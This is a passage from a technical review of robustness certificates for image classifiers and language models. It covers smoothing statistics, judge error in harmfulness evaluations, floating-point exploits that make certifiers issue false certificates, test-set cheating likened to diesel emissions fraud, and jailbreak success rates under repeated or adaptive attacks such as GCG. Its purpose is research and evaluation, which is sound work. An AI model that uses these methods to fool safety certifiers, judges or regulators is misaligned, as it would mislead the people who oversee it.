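The erase-and-check certificate covers only a filter, and a reader who doesn't know this could mistake it for a guarantee about the language model's output. Certification also requires that earlier trials not affect how the model behaves in later ones. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a program that returns one class for its first million calls and another class after that. Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of an input would certify the first class by a unanimous vote, but later users would get the second. Anyone who certifies a system with memory should therefore say whether they cleared it between trials.

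A radius can't be interpreted without its norm and the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by 127 brightness levels, but if they run from 0 to 255, the same radius doesn't allow a change of even one level. The same problem can arise within a single paper. Cohen and colleagues adopted an earlier method's image preprocessing to compare against it, and they warn that the resulting CIFAR-10 radii are not comparable with those elsewhere in their paper.

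An average-case bound also needs a stated sampling distribution, which for a language model includes the temperature. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt from one model, they saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### The numbers ε, δ and n

A reader who sees no ε will probably assume it is zero. Some papers make this worse by using "confidence" to mean 1 − ε. *PROVEN* lists the largest radius it can certify at "confidence" levels from 99.99% down to 5%. At the 5% level, up to 95% of the random perturbations may change the network's answer.

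Readers need to know δ because the same data can support almost any ε. If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.2% with δ = 0.5, 1.0% with δ = 0.05, and 2.3% with δ = 0.001. Readers also need to know whether a stated limit already includes δ. In one variant of their certificate, Zargarbashi and colleagues subtract δ from the tolerated error rate before calibration, so adding it again would count it twice.

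The number of failures should appear next to n. With δ = 0.05, an upper bound of 1% can come from 299 trials without a failure or from 10,000 trials with 83 failures. The first network may never fail, while the second fails about 0.8% of the time.

If the tester did not fix n, the number of noisy copies, in advance, the paper has to state how it corrected for testing more than once. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* describes a method by Horváth and colleagues that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies, and gives each attempt a quarter of δ. For a unanimous vote, the smaller δ raises the number of copies needed by about 20%. Running the same four attempts at the full δ could make the error probability up to four times the stated one.

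### Abstentions and judges

Leaving abstentions out of an accuracy calculation can reverse a comparison. Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs using 100 noisy copies of each and got 65% right and 23% wrong, with 12% abstentions. With 10,000 copies, they got 69% right and 30% wrong, with 1% abstentions. Among the photographs that received an answer, accuracy was 74% with 100 copies and 70% with 10,000, although 10,000 copies produced more correct answers.

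A paper must disclose which judge it used, because different judges can give different failure rates for the same answers. For example, a word list counts a refusal that repeats a forbidden word as harmful, but most people would not. For robustness over a distribution of inputs, the paper must also disclose whether the oracle was a verifier or an attack.

### Five hundred certificates at once

Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs with δ = 0.001 for each. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false and the errors are independent, all 500 hold together with probability

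> 0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The true probability may be higher, because 0.1% is an upper limit on the probability of each error. If the errors are not independent, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.5.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of certificates. Here each certificate gets δ = 0.000002, so all 500 hold simultaneously with probability at least 99.9%, whether or not the errors are independent. Certifying the same radius then takes 1.9 times as many noisy copies when the vote is unanimous and about 2.2 times as many when it is divided. The original experiment took about 15 hours at 110 seconds per photograph, so the corrected one would take 29 to 34 hours. Alternatively, the tester could keep the 100,000 copies and accept slightly smaller radii, with the largest possible radius falling from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

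Holm's method is slightly better than Bonferroni's for some purposes. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), whose approach needs many certificates to hold at the same time, recommends it. With two certificates and δ = 0.001, Bonferroni's method tests both at 0.0005. Holm's method tests the one with the stronger evidence at 0.0005 and, if it passes, the other at 0.001. Its drawback is that it only checks whether each vote share exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, so every certificate that passes gets the radius for that threshold, even if its vote share was much larger.

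Someone who only wants to know the certified accuracy doesn't need all 500 certificates to be true. With more than 99.9% confidence, at most four are false, so a reported certified accuracy of 49% means at least 48.2%. A similar correction, which Cohen and colleagues derive in an appendix, gives 48.0%. They call the difference negligible and report the uncorrected figure as "approximate certified accuracy". This is reasonable, since the choice of photographs adds more uncertainty. With only 500 of them, the 95% interval for the accuracy on all such photographs extends about 4.4 percentage points to either side.

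The correction matters much more when someone tries many systems and publishes the bound for the best one. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of the instructions for a language model that screens requests, and each version misses slightly more than 1% of malicious ones. A version passes 299 trials without a miss about 5% of the time. If each version gets its own trials, at least one passes with probability 99.4%, and the company can publish a false certificate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) avoids this by dividing δ among the candidate instructions before computing their Clopper-Pearson bounds. In the example, this raises the number of trials from 299 to 757, and the company can use the same 757 malicious requests for every version. The reader has to know how many versions the company tried, including those it discarded.

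### Four certificates compared

The table compares four published certificates of different kinds. C-SafeGen, by Kang and colleagues, filters a language model's answers as the model generates them.

| | Cohen and colleagues | *PROVEN* | Blohm and colleagues | C-SafeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model certified | smoothed | base | base | language model with filter |
| What varies | any change within an ℓ2 radius | random change to each pixel within a radius | the input image | the prompt and the answer |
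| ε | none | 0.0001, as "99.99% confidence" | 0.0001 with an attack, 0.0025 with a verifier | average risk of 10% |
| δ | 0.001 per image | none needed | 0.01 | not stated |
| n | 100, then 100,000 per image | none needed | 989,534 or 31,635 images | not stated |
| Oracle or judge | comparison of classes | linear bounds | attack or verifier | the filter's own guardrail model |
| Missing or easy to miss | main accuracy figures include the few certificates that may be false | Gaussian noise can leave the region where the bounds hold | the images are noisy copies of a much smaller set | δ and the size of the calibration set |

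Only C-SafeGen's omissions prevent a reader from checking the bound. For the other three, a careful reader can work out what the certificate means, but not from the headline figure alone. A fuller version of Cohen and colleagues' headline would be:

> The smoothed model (ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25) is both correct and certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 on 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Abstentions count as failures. Each certificate uses 100 noisy copies of the photograph to choose the class and 100,000 to bound the probability that the network predicts that class under noise. This bound fails with probability at most δ = 0.001 per photograph. The theorem behind the certificate assumes exact arithmetic.

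### Errors in the certifier

The theorems in this field assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Certifiers can also contain bugs. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws in the certifier for Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks. This certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin between two classes can change, and certifies an image at radius r if its margin exceeds L·r.

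The first flaw was in the code that estimates L. It repeatedly divides a vector by its length, after adding 0.000000001 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If the network's weights are small enough, the added number is larger than the length, and the estimate of L comes out far too small. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the certifier had marked as robust.

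The second flaw made the certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius, even though such an input lies on a boundary between classes. An attacker can find one by gradient descent. The third was a rounding error that made the computed L zero in a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, so every input got a certificate.

Fixing the bugs would not have been enough, because power iteration approaches the right value of L from below. Suppose a layer multiplies one number by 3 and another by 4, so it stretches a vector by a factor of at most 4. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives 3.54, 3.78 and 3.92. Stopping early therefore gives too small an L and too large a radius. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above. On the same layer, it gives 5, 4.28 and 4.05, all of which are safe to use.

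The verified certifier certified almost as many digit images at radius 0.3 as the unverified code did (95.74% versus 95.76%). Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but this is needed only once per network. Certifying each image then takes about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding in the network

Even this certifier can issue false certificates, because its proof applies to a network that computes with exact numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates in three networks that ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. For ordinarily trained networks, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, an attack on every certified test image found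 none.

The result changes if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the final layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two steps nearly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers use up most of the digits, and the rounding errors remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still approved 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same trick produced 204 false certificates for a clothing-image classifier and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. These counts are minimums, since the search could have missed some.

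Murray's own certifier adds a proven limit on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. It rejected every certificate he had refuted and lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in higher precision recovered most of the loss. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program he ran does not.

Rounding errors can make a smoothing certificate false. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers "yes" if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic, the answer is always "yes". On a computer, every noisy copy of 210/255 passed the test, because adding the noise had already rounded it, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The majority answer is therefore "yes" at 210/255 and "no" at 0, which is only 0.82 away. Yet with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certified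 a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, and the Clopper-Pearson bound would raise it to 1.9.

The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping, so that a copy cannot be traced to one image. Rounding leaves traces that can identify the source image, especially in images with thousands of values. Voráček and Hein used these traces to construct a classifier that gets a certificate of radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each has an adversarial example within distance 1. Such a classifier can be built from standard layers. Voráček and Hein also give a corrected procedure for images with a fixed number of brightness levels. It adds almost no computation, and on the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones.

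Attackers can also exploit unmodified networks. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples just inside the certified radius of such networks. On a digit network that a leading verifier had certified, their attack succeeded for up to 15% of images when they measured the size of the change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The success rate was lower but not zero when they used a strict upper bound on the size. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, because rounding error grows with the number of features and operations. In some cases the attack still worked at the radius minus 0.1. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* recommends interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

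The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision or order of operations and change their answers. These networks fooled every verifier tested, including ones that handle their own rounding correctly, because those verifiers bound the exact network and not the one that runs. The phrase "floating-point soundness", which the developers of the verifier PyRAT use in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, could mean either that the verifier handles its own rounding correctly or that its bound holds for the network that runs. A paper should make clear which meaning it intends, and state the precision and hardware on which the network will run.

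These errors are probably too small to worry about at the usual radii if the network's users trained it themselves. They matter most when the developer who supplies the weights also benefits from the certificate.

### Certificates as evidence for regulators

Voráček and Hein expect certification agencies to evaluate certified robustness, because the European Union's AI Act requires a certain level of robustness in safety-critical uses. They describe how a company seeking approval for a product could cheat if it knew the test images. It would use a rounding-sensitive classifier for those images and an ordinary network for everything else, much as car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test. An agency could prevent this by keeping its test images secret and running a certifier that accounts for rounding.

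Cullen and colleagues complain that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly says that AI regulation lacks measurable thresholds, and proposes to supply them with RoMA and its extension, gRoMA. gRoMA draws random inputs from one category, such as images of one kind of object, computes a RoMA score for each, and averages the scores. The average has a guaranteed margin of error.

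A regulator who received such a score would need most of the items above. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one percentage point with 99% confidence requires about 26,500 inputs per category. That margin covers only the error from sampling inputs, not errors in the normal curve behind each RoMA score.

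## Why the methods do not yet scale to large language models

More computing power would remove some of the obstacles to certifying large language models, but no amount would remove those that concern the meaning of prompts and answers or the behaviour of attackers.

### What a certificate costs

Smoothing certificates for images usually use 100,000 noisy copies of each image. If a language model wrote a 500-token answer to each of 100,000 altered copies of a prompt, it would generate 50 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list both give a price of $40 per million output tokens, for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra respectively. Certifying one prompt with either model would therefore cost $2,000, not counting the judge or the tokens of the altered prompts. The cheapest model on OpenAI's list, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.25 per million output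 tokens at a discounted rate, which would reduce the total to $12.50.

Average-case certificates for a single prompt need no altered copies, only repeated answers:

| Certificate | Answers | Cost at $40 per million tokens | Cost at $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate at most 1%, 95% confidence | 299 | $6 | $0.04 |
| Harmful rate at most 0.1%, 99.9% confidence | 6,905 | $138 | $0.86 |
| Smoothing with 100,000 copies | 100,000 | $2,000 | $12.50 |
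| Harmful rate at most one in a billion, 95% confidence | 3 billion | $60 million | $375,000 |

Any company that trains such models can afford to test for a limit of 0.1%. The test in the last row is not yet practical. It is expensive, and it is harsh because all three billion answers have to be harmless. A model that fails once in ten billion answers would pass only 74% of the time. People could not check the answers either, since one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 950 years without sleep.

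Voting in deployment costs money too. A 500-token answer costs 2 cents at the higher price, so a vote over 100 such answers costs $2.

More computation cannot remove some limits, such as the cap on how many changed tokens a vote over fragments can certify and the dimension barrier for images. Deterministic verifiers would need both more memory and tighter bounds to scale.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

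Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, so even a failure rate of one in a billion may be too high. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, however small, that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They then estimate the risk at larger scales by extrapolating how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

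Suppose that, when prompts are ranked by their probability p of getting the harmful answer, the top 1% begins at p = 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third in magnitude, from 6 to 4. Under the forecasting rule, it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the next values are 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸. The forecast from a test with 1,000 prompts would be that the worst of 100,000 prompts gets the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

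When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The method is useful for finding problems before release, but it provides no failure probability δ and cannot replace an upper bound. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt.

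### Which prompts mean the same

A natural perturbation set for a prompt would be every text with the same meaning, but nobody has a procedure for listing those texts. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of proposed laws that would require a chatbot to admit it is not human. Users can ask "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", or phrase the question in a nearly infinite number of other ways.

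Counting changed words does not capture this set. Another of their examples is a user who asks whether it is safe to take some painkillers with a glass of wine. Replacing "wine" with "water" changes one word but may change the right answer. "Can I drink while I'm on these tablets?" means much the same as the original but uses almost entirely different words. A certificate for one-word changes would cover the question about water but not the rephrased question about alcohol.

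The alternative is to verify a region around each sentence in an embedding space, where sentences with similar meanings should lie close together. Most points in the space do not correspond to any sentence, so usually only a tiny fraction of a verified region is real text. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between such regions and real language the "embedding gap". They found that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new paraphrases.

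A region can also contain a sentence whose meaning differs from the original's. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences fall inside one verified region, the classifier gives them the same label and so gets one of them wrong.

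Casadio and colleagues reduce these problems by drawing a rotated box around the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrases, instead of a ball around the sentence alone. These boxes were easier to verify and contained more new paraphrases. More computing power would allow larger boxes, but those would contain more sentences with other meanings.

### Which answers count as the same

A majority vote works if the possible answers fall into a few classes. A thousand altered copies of the painkiller question would probably produce a thousand different texts, none with a majority. The system therefore has to sort answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless" and certify the class. The certificate covers only what the classes measure, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect certificate of harmlessness.

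Researchers also have to choose where to draw the line between classes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or higher as harmful. A 3 means that the model gave some relevant information with major caveats. The raters also considered whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could count as harmful. Another team might reasonably start at 4, or require instructions that work, and would then certify a different failure rate for the same model.

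### A judge that errs more often than ε

Suppose a judge mislabels 1% of a model's answers and flags none of 6,905 answers as harmful. With δ = 0.001, the zero-failure test limits the rate of flagged answers to 0.1%. But all the judge's errors could be harmful answers that it let through, so the true harmful rate could be as high as 1.1%. Billions more unflagged answers would only lower this limit to about 1%, so the test cannot certify a harmful rate of 0.1% with this judge.

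False alarms cause the opposite problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

> flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

where TPR is the share of bad answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the judge flags 1% of the answers of a perfect model and 1.089% of the answers of a model that fails 0.1% of the time. In 6,905 answers, that is 69 flags against 75, while chance alone moves the count by about eight.

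Feng and colleagues correct for this by estimating both error rates from a small sample labeled by people, then setting a stricter passing threshold to allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. This can help when the tolerance is large. For example, suppose the tolerance is 25% at 95% confidence, and the tester has 100 human labels, 25 of them "bad", and 10,000 labels from a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. By their formula, the model passes if its estimated failure rate is below 18.8%. With the human labels alone, the same approximation gives 17.9%. The threshold would be 24.1% if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, so the uncertainty in estimating them removes most of the benefit.

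For small tolerances, using the judge increases the number of human labels needed. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% with the judge that has an FPR of 1%, the formula requires about 34,000 human-labelled good answers for a perfect model to pass even half the time, however many answers the judge labels. Without a judge, people could certify the same model by labelling 2,995 answers. The TPR is also hard to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only one bad answer on average if the failure rate is 0.1%.

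Real judges can be much worse than these. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four widely used judges on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. They would do better on a random sample, because people labeled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals. Still, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful.

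Using several judges does not solve the problem, because they make similar mistakes. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge was typically right 30% of the time or less. Reusing one calibration for several models is also risky, because a judge's accuracy can differ between them. The same judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and up to 58% of another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a correction whose confidence intervals include the uncertainty from calibration, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one calibration across models needs justification. Each new model probably needs fresh human labels. Human labels have limits too. A check of 90 labelling assignments in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found 95% agreement, and if people disagree about one answer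 in twenty, it is unclear what a harmful rate of 0.1% means for answers like these.

### An attacker who tries again

Attackers have no reason to draw their prompts from a certificate's distribution, and they can adapt to a defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks designed for particular defences got past 12 of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

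An attacker who stays inside the certified distribution can still succeed by trying repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.0001 per attempt, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 500 tokens per answer and $40 per million tokens, these attempts cost the attacker $200. To limit the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the model's failure rate per attempt must be below about one in 195,000. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes 584,000 answers, all harmless, and costs $11,700. The tester pays 58 times as much as the attacker, and this ratio is the same for any number of attempts.

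Attempts on the same request are not independent if some requests are easier to get through than others. Suppose one attack works 2% of the time on every request, while a rival always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest. After one attempt, the rival has succeeded on five times as many requests, but after 15 attempts the first attack has succeeded on 26% of requests and the rival still on 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where randomly changing the characters of a prompt overtook an attack that had looked stronger by the fifteenth attempt.

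One method predicts attack success over many attempts by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual requests. Under the fitted distribution, the share of requests that are still unsuccessful falls in proportion to N^(−a), where N is the number of attempts. For example, if a = 0.4 and 60% of requests are still unsuccessful after 100 attempts, about 24% will be after 1,000. With data from 100 attempts, the method's predictions for 1,000 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. But the method assumes that every request eventually succeeds, so it will overstate the risk if the language model never answers some of them.

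Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers, and the usual scoring rule then counts the attack as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, repeated sampling with random character changes appeared to be the best attack but came last after a correction for false alarms.

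### What size does not make harder

A larger model raises the price of each sample but not the number of samples, and prices are falling. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did. Testers can also use fewer than 100,000 copies, a convention from image classification. Using 1,000 would cut the price of the $2,000 certificate to $20. For short answers, a search like BEAVER's can be even cheaper.

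Certifying a filter instead of the whole model costs even less. A filter that reads a 400-token prompt and answers "harmful" or "harmless" generates about one token. Running it on a thousand copies of the prompt would cost about $3.20 at the higher input price of $8 per million tokens, and 2 cents at GPT-6 Luna's rate. A small dedicated classifier would be cheaper still. The filter also has only two classes, so a vote makes sense, but it can still miss a reworded request.

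Judge error is also avoidable for some questions, because a program can check exactly whether an answer contains an address from a fixed list or picks the right option in a multiple-choice test. Certificates for language models are most trustworthy on narrow questions like these.

### Does robustness grow with capacity?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, claim that larger models are provably more robust. According to their theorem, a model's safe radius, the size of the largest attack it can withstand, grows with the square root of its capacity, so quadrupling the capacity would double the radius. If this held for real language models, making them larger would help make them robust.

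The theorem is about a model with a single layer of simplified attention, without softmax. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the next value. The attacker does not change any words but shifts the distribution of regression problems by a distance ρ. The bound on the worst-case error is

> ordinary error + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N + a small remainder

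where d is the number of input variables and m is the width of an attention head, which stands for capacity.

The claim depends entirely on the factor √(d/m), which the proof assumes. The proof starts from the result that the trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Neither the ridge regression formula nor the proof's bound on how fast the predictions can change contains m. The factor enters only through "scaling assumptions" about the attention heads. The proof checker Lean verified the key derivations, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but this does not show that the assumptions hold for any real model.

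The last attack term does not depend on m. With 16 examples, a tolerated increase in error of 1 and the paper's value of C₂ = 1/2, this term alone keeps the provable radius below 2.83 for every m. The square-root growth therefore cannot continue indefinitely.

In simulations of the regression task, the safe radius grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted square root of m. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They defined the safe radius as the largest share of flipped labels at which the model still classified at least 70% of new cases correctly. For the Qwen2.5 models, the radius rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion, but with four examples the 7-billion model had a slightly smaller radius than the 3-billion one (0.57 against 0.60).

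These results are weak support for the theorem. Head width doubled only once in this series, between the two smallest models, and the radius grew by 16% instead of the predicted 41%. The paper attributes the later gain to extra layers, but the theorem covers only a single layer, and a Cerebras model with 24 layers did worse than one with 12. The radii above 0.5 are also suspicious. If more than half the labels are wrong, a model that learned from the examples would usually answer wrongly. A model that still gets 70% right must be relying on what it learned in pretraining, so the test partly measures how well a model ignores its examples.

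Ehghaghi and colleagues tested actual jailbreaks and counted the arithmetic operations each attack used rather than its attempts. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. They added up the operations of the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker, and reported how many an attack used before it succeeded on half the harmful requests. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, this number rose 20-fold for GCG, the automated suffix search, but only 2.8-fold for an attack that puts the request into ready-made templates.

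Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size, since GCG runs the target more than a hundred times per step and each run of the larger model takes 14 times as many operations. The success rates within ten steps measure resistance better. GCG's rate fell from 99% to 73%, but the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%, and an attacker can choose the template attack.

Training affected attack success more than model size did in these experiments. GCG succeeded on 100%, 31%, 52% and 54% of requests, respectively, against versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 from four successive stages of training. Safety training for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered the success rate of an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.
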